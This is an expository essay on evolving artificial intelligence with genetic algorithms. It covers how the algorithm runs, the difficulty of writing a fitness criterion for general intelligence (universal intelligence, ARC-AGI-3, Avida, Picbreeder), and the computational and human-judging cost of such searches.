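# Evolving artificial intelligence with genetic algorithms: the fitness criterion and the cost in computation

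## Genetic algorithms and the idea of evolving a mind

A genetic algorithm is a computer search modeled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and makes the next population from altered and recombined copies of the better ones. Researchers have used such searches to lay out circuits, schedule factory jobs and predict the structure of proteins. Some have also hoped to evolve an artificial mind, reasoning that since natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, a computer that ran selection for long enough on the right sort of candidate might do the same. Mitchell (1995) explained in *Genetic Algorithms* that the idea appealed to many AI researchers because they had come to think the rules behind intelligence were too complex to write by hand, and hoped that intelligence would emerge from much simpler rules.

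Evolving a mind on a computer faces two obstacles. First, the programmer usually has to supply a rule for which candidates are better, and the rule has to work at every step from the first random candidates to the finished mind. Natural selection needs no such rule, because organisms that leave no offspring drop out on their own. Second, the search may need more lifetimes, and more computation in each lifetime, than any machine can supply. Both obstacles can be seen in how even a very small genetic algorithm works.

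### How the algorithm runs

Before a genetic algorithm runs, the programmer decides how to encode each candidate solution as a string of symbols, called its genome. Mitchell gives the example of a robot that has to find its way to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits are enough to distinguish forward, backward, left and right, so a 200-bit string encodes a whole route. The number of bit patterns doesn't always match the number of possible values. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, considers a control dial with 1,200 settings. Ten bits give only 1,024 patterns, so eleven are needed. Eleven bits give 2,048 patterns, and the programmer must decide what to do with the 848 that correspond to no setting.

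The program then fills the first population with random strings and evaluates them. An evaluation is one test of one candidate against the fitness criterion, the rule that decides which candidates leave copies. A fitness function is a criterion in the form of a formula that returns a score. In the robot example, the robot follows the encoded route, and the program counts how many steps it still is from the exit. Fewer steps mean a higher score.

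In the next step, selection, the program draws parents at random, with odds that favour high scorers. In a common scheme, the expected number of times a string is drawn equals its score divided by the population's average score, so a string that scores twice the average is drawn twice on average. The program may draw the same string repeatedly, and it may miss a good one by chance.

The parents then reproduce in pairs. With a fixed probability, often around 0.7, the program performs crossover, cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the tails. Otherwise it copies the parents unchanged. Mutation then gives every bit in the offspring a small chance, perhaps one in a thousand, of flipping. The offspring replace the old population, and the program returns to the evaluation step. Each round is a generation, and Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more.

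### Two generations by hand

Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) works through one generation with four eight-bit strings, each scored by its number of ones. The first two columns below come from the book. The third continues the run for another generation, using random outcomes that are invented but possible.

| Start | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
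| 00000110 (2) | 10110000 (3) | 10111110 (6) |
| 11101110 (6) | 01101110 (5) | 01100000 (2) |
| 00100000 (1) | 00100000 (1) | 01101110 (5) |
| 00110100 (3) | 01101110 (5) | 01101111 (6) |
| average 3.0 | average 3.5 | average 4.75 |

The second string initially has six ones, against an average of three, so on average it would be chosen as a parent twice, as it is in Mitchell's example. The program pairs it first with the fourth string and then with the third. The first pair crosses over after the first bit, giving 10110100 and 01101110. The second pair does not cross over, so its offspring are copies. Mutation then turns 10110100 into 10110000 and changes the first bit of the copied second string from one to zero. The best string is lost, but the average number of ones still rises.

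In the second round, suppose the program pairs 10110000 with 01101110 and cuts them in the middle. The front half of the first and the back half of the second make 10111110, with six ones, and the leftover halves make 01100000, with two. The other pair is two copies of 01101110, so crossover changes nothing. A mutation then turns the last bit of one copy into a one.

Crossover only moves ones from string to string and cannot raise the total. The gain in the first generation came from selection. The four parents (counting the best string twice) averaged four ones, and two mutations lowered their offspring's average to 3.5. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, two mutations among 32 bits would occur only about once in 2,000 generations. But mutation was necessary to reach 11111111, because all four starting strings end in zero and selection and crossover alone could never have changed that.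 John Holland, the computer scientist who invented the genetic algorithm, gave mutation this role, as insurance against the permanent loss of a symbol at some position.

Holland also offered a theory of why the procedure should work at all. Take the pattern "ones in positions five, six and seven", whatever the other bits are. One string has it at the start, two have it after one generation and three after two. Holland's Schema Theorem gives a lower bound on such growth:

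expected copies next generation ≥ m × (u / f) × (1 − p_c × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − p_m)^o

Here m is the number of strings that now carry the pattern, u is their average score and f is the average score of the whole population. The last two factors account for damage to the pattern. Crossover occurs with probability p_c and can break a pattern by cutting inside the distance d that it spans in a string of length L. Each of the pattern's o fixed bits may also mutate, with probability p_m. For the pattern above, the bound is 1 × (6/3) × (1 − 0.7 × 2/7) × 0.999³, or about 1.6 copies. Short patterns that keep scoring above average therefore spread. Holland also conjectured that crossover combines them into better and better strings, but this is much less certain than the inequality. Mitchell noted in 1995 that the usual interpretation of the theorem relied on assumptions that might not hold in real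 runs, and that nobody could yet say in general which problems suit a genetic algorithm.

### Landscapes and related methods

Counting ones is an unusually easy problem, because flipping a single bit can improve any string except the perfect one. To describe harder problems, researchers use the fitness landscape, a picture that the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. It shows the set of all possible genomes, with similar genomes next to each other and each genome's fitness drawn as its height. A local peak is a genome that every small change makes less fit, even though a higher peak exists elsewhere.

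A fitness landscape needs only two bits to have a local peak that can trap a search. Mitchell gives an example in which 00 has fitness 0.7, 01 has 1.0, 10 has 0.1 and 11 has 0.0. A search that always moves to the better neighbour ends at 01 from any starting point. If the fitness of 10 is raised to 0.8, the same search can get stuck there, because both neighbours, 00 and 11, are worse, and it would have to change both bits at once to reach 01. A population is less likely to get stuck, because its members can occupy different parts of the landscape and crossover can make long jumps, but it still can. Mitchell admits that this picture simplifies biology, where an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it and so the landscape changes as they evolve.

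Evolutionary search can also work on candidates other than bit strings. Neuroevolution is evolutionary search over neural networks, where the genome encodes the connection strengths (weights), the wiring, or both. Evolution strategies work directly on a vector of numbers. Ingo Rechenberg introduced them in the 1960s to tune the shapes of devices such as airfoils, and his first version used one parent and one mutated offspring. Modern versions create many variants by adding random noise to the vector, score them, and move the vector towards the variants that scored well.

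Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. An evolutionary search needs only a fitness score for each candidate, so it can work where the gradient can't be calculated, but each score gives far less guidance about what to change than a gradient does.

### Where the idea came from

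The idea of evolving a mind is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and he looked for a quicker method. He suggested building a machine as simple as a child's mind and then educating it. Since nobody could expect to get the child machine right the first time, the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

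Turing hoped that an experimenter could work faster than natural evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because an experimenter who has traced the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. Turing did not estimate how much time either advantage would save.

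In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) evolved finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and a table that gives the next state and the output for every input. They held that intelligent behaviour requires the ability to predict one's environment, so they scored the machines on guessing the next symbol in a sequence. The program mutated a machine at random, ran parent and offspring on the symbols seen so far, and kept whichever scored higher. They followed this paper with a book, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966).

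Holland, by contrast, set out at the University of Michigan to study adaptation as a general phenomenon, and his 1975 book presented the genetic algorithm as an abstraction of it. Earlier schemes relied on mutation alone, and he added crossover within a large population. Artificial intelligence was among the intended uses, and the subtitle of the later edition of *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Holland, 1992) lists it with biology and control. The idea still has advocates. Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, announced what he describes as the first textbook on neuroevolution, and in an article for the technology company Cognizant he argues that intelligence can emerge through evolution as well as through learning from data.

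### What a run costs

The price of any such search follows from the way it runs:

total cost = generations × population × cost of one evaluation

Evaluating a candidate means running both the candidate itself and the test environment, which is the maze, opponents or simulated world in which it has to act. Running a neural network means computing its response at every moment of the test. Selection, crossover and mutation also take computation, but usually so little by comparison that the identity omits them.

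Whitley's example uses a population of 200 and about 50 generations, which makes about 10,000 evaluations. At an hour each, these would take one computer more than a year. Two hundred computers working in parallel could finish in about 50 hours, but the total computation would be the same, and the generations would still have to run one after another.

We can also use the identity to count arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. A small network with 1,000 weights needs roughly 2,000 operations for one response, a multiplication and an addition per weight, and so 2 million for a test of 1,000 steps. If the simulated world takes 10,000 operations a step, it adds another 10 million. Whitley's 10,000 evaluations come to 1.2 × 10^11 operations, a small job for a laptop, and five sixths of them are used to simulate the world rather than run the network. An estimate that counts only the candidates'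 networks can therefore be far too low.

Even early experiments required many fitness evaluations. *The Genesys System* describes evolving artificial ants, controlled by finite-state machines or neural networks, to follow a broken trail across a grid. It reports that a large fraction of the population was nearly perfect after 100 to 200 generations. With the project's typical population of about 65,000, that is 6.5 to 13 million evaluations to evolve a skill well short of an insect's.

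Both of Turing's advantages affect these factors. Well-chosen mutations would reduce the number of generations. An experimenter's judgement might too, but a person would have to spend time on every evaluation.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod reduced the computation needed to test fitness on a smaller problem, evolving strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. According to Mitchell, each of Axelrod's runs tested only 1,000 strategies (20 in each of 50 generations) out of 2^70 possible ones. He scored them against eight opponents picked from a tournament of 63, because results against those eight predicted results against the whole field. This cut the computation needed for scoring by a factor of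 almost eight.

Many of the evolved strategies scored well above Tit for Tat, which had won the tournament by copying its opponent's last move. The highest scorers exploited weaknesses in several of the eight strategies they were scored against, and Mitchell cautions that they would not necessarily do well against other opponents. Scores against those eight had predicted the strength of strategies written by people, but they became less reliable once they were used to select which strategies would reproduce.

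Anyone who hopes to evolve a mind still has to decide what the evaluation should measure, given that the goal is general intelligence and the early candidates will have none. They also have to estimate how large the three factors in the identity would have to be: the number of generations, the number of candidates in each, and the computation needed for each candidate and the world that tests it.

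## Why intelligence is hard to state as a fitness function

To evolve a robot that finds an exit, a programmer can score each candidate by how many steps it is from the exit. General intelligence has no obvious measure like this. Psychologists and computer scientists have devised many tests of it, but mostly to compare people or finished machines. A test that does this well can still be useless for choosing between two random networks at the start of a run.

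### What the criterion has to do

Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, lists seven properties that a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can solve as wide a range of problems as a person) should have. They include low cost, a numerical score instead of a pass or fail, and a range wide enough to cover both primitive and advanced systems. Rohrer wanted a yardstick for comparing research projects. An evolutionary search applies its criterion to every candidate in every generation, usually with nobody looking at the individual results, so it needs at least the following:

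- A computer can calculate the score without a person's help.
- The calculation is cheap.
- The score separates better from worse among the first, feeble candidates.
- Only the quality that the programmer wants earns a high score.
- The score does not run out at the top, so selection can still tell good candidates from better ones late in the run.

Cost matters because evaluations make up almost the whole price of a run, so doubling the length of the test nearly doubles that price.

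A fitness function can also easily reward the wrong quality. Rohrer imagines a company that measures its concern for safety by the number of reported injuries, and so could get a perfect result by having nobody work. The number of offspring, which decides the outcome in nature, is no better as a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth by that measure.

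The table compares four possible criteria with these requirements. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, is a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that a system has to work out without instructions.

| Requirement | Conversation test | Battery of tests | Universal intelligence | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can score it | no | yes | no | yes |
| Cheap | no | if short | no | for small candidates |
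| Separates feeble candidates | no | only with very easy items | yes, in theory | no |
| Only intelligence scores well | doubtful | no, specialists can win | yes, by definition | doubtful |
| Room at the top | no | until candidates master every item | yes | little left by September 2026 |

### Conversation and test batteries

Turing proposed to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Rohrer objects that this gives only a pass or a fail, which is of little use for systems far from the threshold. A random network that prints gibberish fails, and so does a much better one that has evolved to print real words. The test also can't rank candidates once they can all pass.

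Rohrer suggests a finer scale that would compare machines with people of different ages, or even with other species. That might help from the level of a small child upwards, but conversation is still no use for ranking candidates that have no language, and every evaluation needs a human judge.

A computer can mark a battery of many different tests and produce a single score. This works well for people because those who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, stresses that this correlation depends on both the tests and the population. We can't assume that a population of evolved programs would show it.

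Even among people, the correlation between tests varies. In one of Spearman's comparisons, it averaged 0.78 in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same drop as ability rises among programs that had competed at video games and among simple artificial agents. He found it in neither group, but he considers two cases too few to settle whether more able programs are also more general.

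If the correlation is missing, an agent can raise its average by specialising. On ten tests, each marked out of 100, a generalist that gets 50 on every one averages 50, while a specialist that gets 100 on six and zero on four averages 60 and leaves more offspring. The programmer could score candidates by their worst result instead, but then every candidate would score zero until one made some progress on the hardest test.

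Test items may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Legg and Hutter note that some human intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks, which are trivial for a computer. Rohrer points out that rats sometimes do better than people at weighing risk and reward, so on a scale based on maximising reward, a machine could advance from human-level to rodent-level intelligence.

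### A formula that no computer can evaluate

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing particular tests by including, in effect, all of them. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment can be anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. The agent's score is:

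Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

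The weights strongly favour simple environments. If a coin-guessing game takes 20 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000 (both invented figures), the coin game can add up to about a millionth to an agent's score, while chess can add at most about 10^−301. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, therefore scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program does slightly better than chance in a vast number of environments.

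In theory, this meets several requirements for a fitness criterion. A network that has only learned to repeat a rewarded action scores higher than a random one, and a high score requires general ability.

But no computer can calculate K(μ). To prove that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to show that no shorter program produces the same description. We could run the shorter programs and look at their output, but some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those. A longer search may improve the estimate by finding a shorter program, but it can't in general prove that this program is the shortest. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, and computing the expected reward in even one of them may be infeasible.

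Legg and Hutter say that they offer a definition, not a practical test, and that a test could only estimate the value from a finite sample of environments. Such an estimate can have loopholes that the definition doesn't. Legg and Hutter compare this to defining a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, since someone could then construct a regular sequence that passes them all. An evolutionary search on a fixed sample of environments selects whatever scores well on that sample, including solutions that exploit these loopholes.

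Another difficulty is that the score depends on the choice of programming language. A different language changes K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, which could easily change which of two candidates reproduces. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that a human might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. So a search that maximised Υ could produce something very unlike a human mind.

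### A benchmark with little room left

People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That system was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest language models of the time. A population of small random networks would almost certainly do no better, and any differences between their scores would be mostly luck.

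By September the benchmark had the opposite problem. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. This is the score to compare with other models' scores. The same day, the model scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available. So the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

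The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. If even the makers of ARC-AGI-3 don't treat a high score as proof of general intelligence, selection on the benchmark could produce candidates that reach the top score without being generally intelligent. The benchmark was also too hard to separate most systems in March, and by September it was too easy, on the more favourable harness, to separate the best.

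### When every candidate scores zero

The usual selection scheme divides each candidate's score by the population's average, so if every candidate scores zero, the division is undefined and the program can only pick parents at random. In this situation, called the bootstrap problem, mutation and crossover continue, but the population drifts until some candidate happens to score above zero. Much early work on evolving robot controllers avoided the problem by choosing very simple behaviours, such as driving towards a light, for which researchers could find a graded score by trial and error.

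*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) measured how much intermediate rewards matter. The experiments used Avida, a system in which the candidates are short programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for running time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic function.

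The hardest function they rewarded was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a one wherever the bits match and a zero wherever they differ. Avida's only logical instruction is NAND, which outputs a zero only when both inputs are one. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to move the data around. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

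A program that performed a rewarded function ran faster and so left more copies. The two simplest functions doubled its speed, and the reward doubled again with each additional NAND that a function required, up to a factor of 32 for EQU. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
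| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36 cases, so no single simpler function was necessary. The difference between 46% and 34% might be chance (p = 0.076). The zero out of 50 is certainly not chance, and those populations went through more programs, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the starting length.

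Selection continued in the populations rewarded only for EQU, which tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations. When the desired quality is not rewarded, selection acts on whatever else affects how many copies an organism makes.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, 22 of which the simpler functions also used. A single mutation completed EQU, just after another had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed the earlier, harmful mutation, EQU no longer worked. So even a criterion with well-placed rewards sometimes penalised a necessary step.

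The result for EQU alone depends partly on the strict scoring, which gave no credit for an output with even one wrong bit out of 32. A program that computed AND instead would get three bits in four right on random inputs, and EQU might have evolved from it if the researchers had given partial credit.

A larger problem for anyone hoping to evolve a mind is deciding which intermediate steps to reward. Lenski and colleagues knew how their target was built, so they could work out how many NANDs each function required and set the rewards accordingly. They answer the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by saying that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That answer is fair in biology, where the environment supplies the rewards, but an engineer has to supply them, and nobody has a list of simpler functions that add up to general intelligence.

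### Designing the stages by hand

One way round the bootstrap problem is to change the criterion during the run, starting with an easy task and switching to a harder one once the population can do it. Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, took this approach because general behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or evading predators in any surroundings, are very difficult to evolve directly. They evolved neural networks to chase prey, beginning with easier versions of the chase, and got better and more general behaviour than from networks evolved on the full task from the start.

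But a person has to decide how many stages to use, what each one should reward, and in which generation to switch. There is no general method for finding the best schedule, and a badly chosen intermediate task can make the search do worse than it would on the target task alone. The stages are fairly obvious for chasing prey, since the prey can be slow at first and faster later. For a skill such as scientific reasoning, it is much less clear what a network with no skills should learn first.

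Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the Japanese institute ATR, tried to build an entire brain by dividing the work differently. For his doctoral thesis he had evolved separate networks that made a simulated four-legged animal walk, turn, peck at food and mate. His CAM-Brain project, which started in 1993, extended this to thousands of networks, or modules. A person would specify what each module should do, a genetic algorithm would evolve a network that did it, and people would connect the modules. The modules were to grow inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to simple rules.

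De Garis originally aimed for a billion neurons by 2001. In a 1999 post on the technology forum Slashdot, a reader quoted the project's revised figures of at most 75 million neurons, in 64,000 modules of about 1,000 neurons each. De Garis intended the finished brain to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten.

The project's special hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine, was fast for its time. It could evolve a module in about one second, including tens of thousands of evaluations, so it could have evolved all 64,000 modules in about 18 hours.

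Specifying the modules was a much bigger job. In a forwarded email, de Garis (2000) wrote that he would need several dozen "evolutionary engineers" to specify the functions of the modules, and several "brain architects" for the overall design. If 40 engineers each specified one module every working day, they would need 1,600 working days, or more than six years. De Garis also wrote that he had no experience yet of putting many modules together, and called this his biggest challenge. A module that scores well on its own may not work when connected to thousands of others.

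De Garis took the project to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, in 2000. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and he never completed the kitten's brain. Because the money ran out, the failure doesn't prove the method was unworkable. But the plan still required people to write 64,000 criteria in place of the one nobody could write, and it left architects to design the mind as a whole.

### A smooth series of tests

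In 2008 Shane Legg proposed turning the universal intelligence measure into a practical criterion for artificial evolution. The first problems, in pattern recognition and interaction, would be extremely simple so that even weak candidates could make progress. As candidates learned to solve these, the programmer would add more complex problems and check that the candidates could still solve the old ones, so that their abilities stayed general. The series could continue for as long as anyone could generate harder problems.

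*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes such a series as one way engineers could improve on natural selection. Much of natural selection acts on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. An animal that becomes more intelligent may also need more energy or grow more slowly, and leave fewer offspring as a result. A programmer can leave out these drawbacks and select for intelligence directly.

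Legg's proposal does not solve the problem of putting the tests in a useful order. The universal measure ranks environments by the length of their description, which is not the same as difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the highest reward whatever the agent does. Hard environments with short descriptions cause more trouble. An environment that rewards an agent for factoring a 200-digit number takes only a few lines to describe, yet no small network could earn that reward. A series ordered by description length could place this task near the beginning, where every candidate would score zero.

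Retesting also takes a lot of computation, because a candidate at the thousandth stage has to solve 1,000 problems. With one candidate per stage, the whole series takes 500,500 tests, compared with 1,000 if the programmer tests only the newest problem at each stage. The programmer could retest a random sample of the old problems, but might then not notice that the population has lost a skill. Legg acknowledged that nobody knew how well universal intelligence would work as a fitness function for evolving agents.

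### Predicting text

Fogel, Owens and Walsh scored their finite-state machines in 1965 on guessing the next symbol in a sequence. Applied to enormous collections of text, the same idea has produced a criterion that meets most of the requirements. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and its average error over a text of N symbols is:

error = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(symbol i, given the symbols before it)

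If the model gave the actual next symbol a probability of one half, the error for that symbol is one bit. At a probability of one in a thousand, the error is about ten bits.

This score can separate even very weak candidates. In English text made up of 26 letters and the space, a model that gives all 27 characters the same probability has an error of log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per character. A model that gives the space its actual frequency of about 18%, and all the letters equal probabilities, has an error of 4.53 bits. The second model captures almost nothing about English, but its improvement over the first is unmistakable across a million characters.

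The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to mark these results. Nobody has to design stages either, because a model can lower its error first by learning how common each letter is, then by learning spelling and grammar, and later by keeping track of what a passage is about. These gains are intermediate steps, like the simpler functions in Avida.

Developers have used this criterion with gradient descent, since the error changes smoothly with the network's weights. An evolutionary search could use the same error as its fitness score, but each evaluation would give it much less information about how to change the weights. The success of language models therefore shows that a criterion can lead a random network a long way towards general abilities, but not that an evolutionary search could do the same with a reasonable amount of computation.

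Prediction error measures how well a model predicts what people write, which is sometimes a hard test of intelligence. Working out the solution helps a model predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story or the answer to a mathematics exercise. But most symbols can be predicted without this kind of reasoning. The average error counts a comma as much as the digit that makes a calculation right or wrong, so a model can lower its error by improving its punctuation while its reasoning stays the same.

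A low prediction error doesn't mean that the model's statements are true. If most writers make the same mistake, the best prediction is that mistake. A model predicting a fixed text also never has to act, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could carry out a long plan or recover when something goes wrong.

It is harder to say how capable a model this criterion can produce. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the error cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows exactly how low it can go. The criterion does not reward a model for giving a better answer than the writer gave. But predicting what millions of different people will write takes knowledge that no single writer has, so the criterion continues to reward improvement beyond the level of an average person.

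Text also gives the search the recorded results of human thought, an advantage that natural selection never had. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further on tasks whose results a program can check, and on people's judgements of its answers.

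## Human judgement as the fitness criterion

People can often recognise a quality they can't define, such as cleverness in a reply. Interactive evolution uses this ability. The computer produces the candidates, and a person chooses which ones reproduce. If nobody can write a fitness function for intelligence, perhaps people could pick the candidates that seem more intelligent in each generation.

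### Breeding pictures

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the idea with a program described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Bullock (2006) explains in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that the program shows nine symmetrical line drawings, called biomorphs. The user picks one, and the program replaces all nine with random variants of it. Over many rounds, the drawings come to reflect the user's taste, although the program contains no description of a good drawing.

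Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, bred much more complex images. Each genome was a formula that calculated the colour of each point in the image from that point's coordinates. Mutations could swap one function for another or make the formula longer, so there was no fixed limit on how complex an image could become. Sims used populations of 20 to 40 and let the user choose one or two parents for each generation. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Before the user saw each generation, the program did some of the selecting by discarding any formula that would take too long to draw.

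### Ten or twenty generations

By 2001, researchers had tried interactive evolution on tasks ranging from composing music to fitting hearing aids, where only the wearer can tell what sounds right. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and named human fatigue as the biggest remaining problem. The population can be no larger than the number of images that fit on a screen, or the number of sounds a person can remember. Users normally stop within 10 or 20 generations. Boschetti and Takagi, in *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion*, also put the population size at 10 to 20, so a whole run takes 100 to 400 judgements.

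That is enough for many of the tasks in the survey. People can't distinguish very similar images, so the search can stop at any image in the right region. Researchers also made judging less tiring by asking for a grade out of five or seven instead of a mark out of 100. In simulations, this loss of detail slowed the search significantly only after several tens or hundreds of generations, when a human user would already have stopped. A search for intelligence would run for much longer, so the coarser grades would slow it.

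Some of these systems also let users correct a candidate directly, much as Turing had hoped an experimenter would. In one program for building a picture of a face, the user could lock a feature that already looked right, so that crossover and mutation left it alone. Locking made each round take 30% longer, but the search took less time overall and came significantly closer to the target face. This works because anyone can see which part of a picture is the nose, but in a large evolved neural network it is usually hard to tell which connections are responsible for a good answer.

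### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, worked around user fatigue by letting users continue each other's work. Visitors could start from random images or from any image another user had published, breed new ones for as long as they stayed interested, and publish the results. Each genome was a small neural network that computed an image from its coordinates, and mutations could add nodes and connections. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) count over 7,500 published images, 155,000 selections and 500 registered users by August 2010. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

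The average published image took 151 generations to evolve, with 20 in its last user's session and the rest spread over about ten earlier sessions. Of the 763 top-rated images (those with at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more), only 2% had taken 20 generations or fewer. Secretan and colleagues conclude that a single user would have been unlikely to reach the other 98%.

Longer histories produced more complex networks, but users did not rate the resulting images much higher. The top-rated images had taken 154 generations on average, compared with 151 for all published images, and the correlation between an image's total generations and its rating was only 0.088.

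Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for images in general, so good parents did help. But the 763 top-rated images had only about 280 top-rated children in total, so the other 480 or so top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. Many of those parents may have had too few ratings to qualify, as the average image received only 1.37. Still, a program that let only top-rated images reproduce would have lost most of the best results.

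In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set Picbreeder images as targets and tried to evolve them again. The search failed to reproduce them. Woolley and Stanley argue that the algorithm was not at fault, because it had produced the same images when people did the selecting. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) cites later work in which it helped to reward variety as well as similarity to the target, and gradient descent worked well on networks with fixed wiring. So a computer can reach these images, but similarity to the target is a poor fitness criterion for an evolutionary search.

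Picbreeder's users found those pictures without aiming for them. They kept whatever interested them at the time, and some of it turned out to be useful for something else. Someone who tried to breed a mind by always choosing the candidate that seemed closest to one could fail in the same way as the automatic search. Human judgement helped in Picbreeder partly because different people wanted different things.

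### The judgement budget

If a person judges every candidate once, the time needed is:

judging time = population × generations × time per judgement

A run with a population of 100 and 1,000 generations needs 100,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, they take about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. Ten seconds is enough to decide whether a picture looks good, but not to find out whether a candidate can learn a new subject or recover from a mistake. If a test of intelligence takes an hour, the same run needs 100,000 hours, or 50 working years of 2,000 hours each.

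| Population × generations | Judgements | At 10 seconds each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 67 minutes | 10 weeks |
| 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 7 weeks | 50 years |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.4 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 × 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 14 years | 5,000 years |

(Weeks and years are working time for one person.)

These runs are not large by the standards of evolutionary search. In the Avida experiment, populations rewarded for performing all nine logic functions went through an average of about 12 million programs each. At ten seconds per program, a judge working full time would need about 17 years to evaluate one such population.

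Hiring more judges shortens the run without reducing the total labour. With 100 judges, each generation of 100 candidates takes one hour and 1,000 generations take half a working year, but the employer still pays for 50 years of labour. Picbreeder got its 155,000 selections free because some people enjoyed breeding pictures. Even there, most visitors only looked, and the ten most active users published over half of the top-rated images. Testing thousands of nearly identical networks for signs of reasoning would probably attract fewer volunteers.

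Human judges also have trouble selecting for intelligence in the early generations. They can select for faces almost from the start because people easily see a face in a few smudges, but random networks show no comparable hint of intelligence. Human judges therefore don't solve the bootstrap problem unless someone first finds simpler behaviour for them to select.

### Judging only some of the candidates

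Showing the person only a few candidates can save time. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues describe such a method in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*. Once every few generations, the user sees a small part of a large population and picks the best candidate. They report that the user makes a tenth as many evaluations as in an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm with a small population. The saving could be greater when the algorithm runs for many generations. If a person judged five candidates in every tenth generation, our run of 1,000 generations would need 500 judgements instead of 100,000. At an hour each, these would take three months.

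The program still needs scores for the candidates that nobody has seen. A simple method is to assume that a candidate is about as good as the judged candidates with the most similar genomes. Takagi describes a system that predicted scores for 200 candidates this way and showed the user only the ten most promising.

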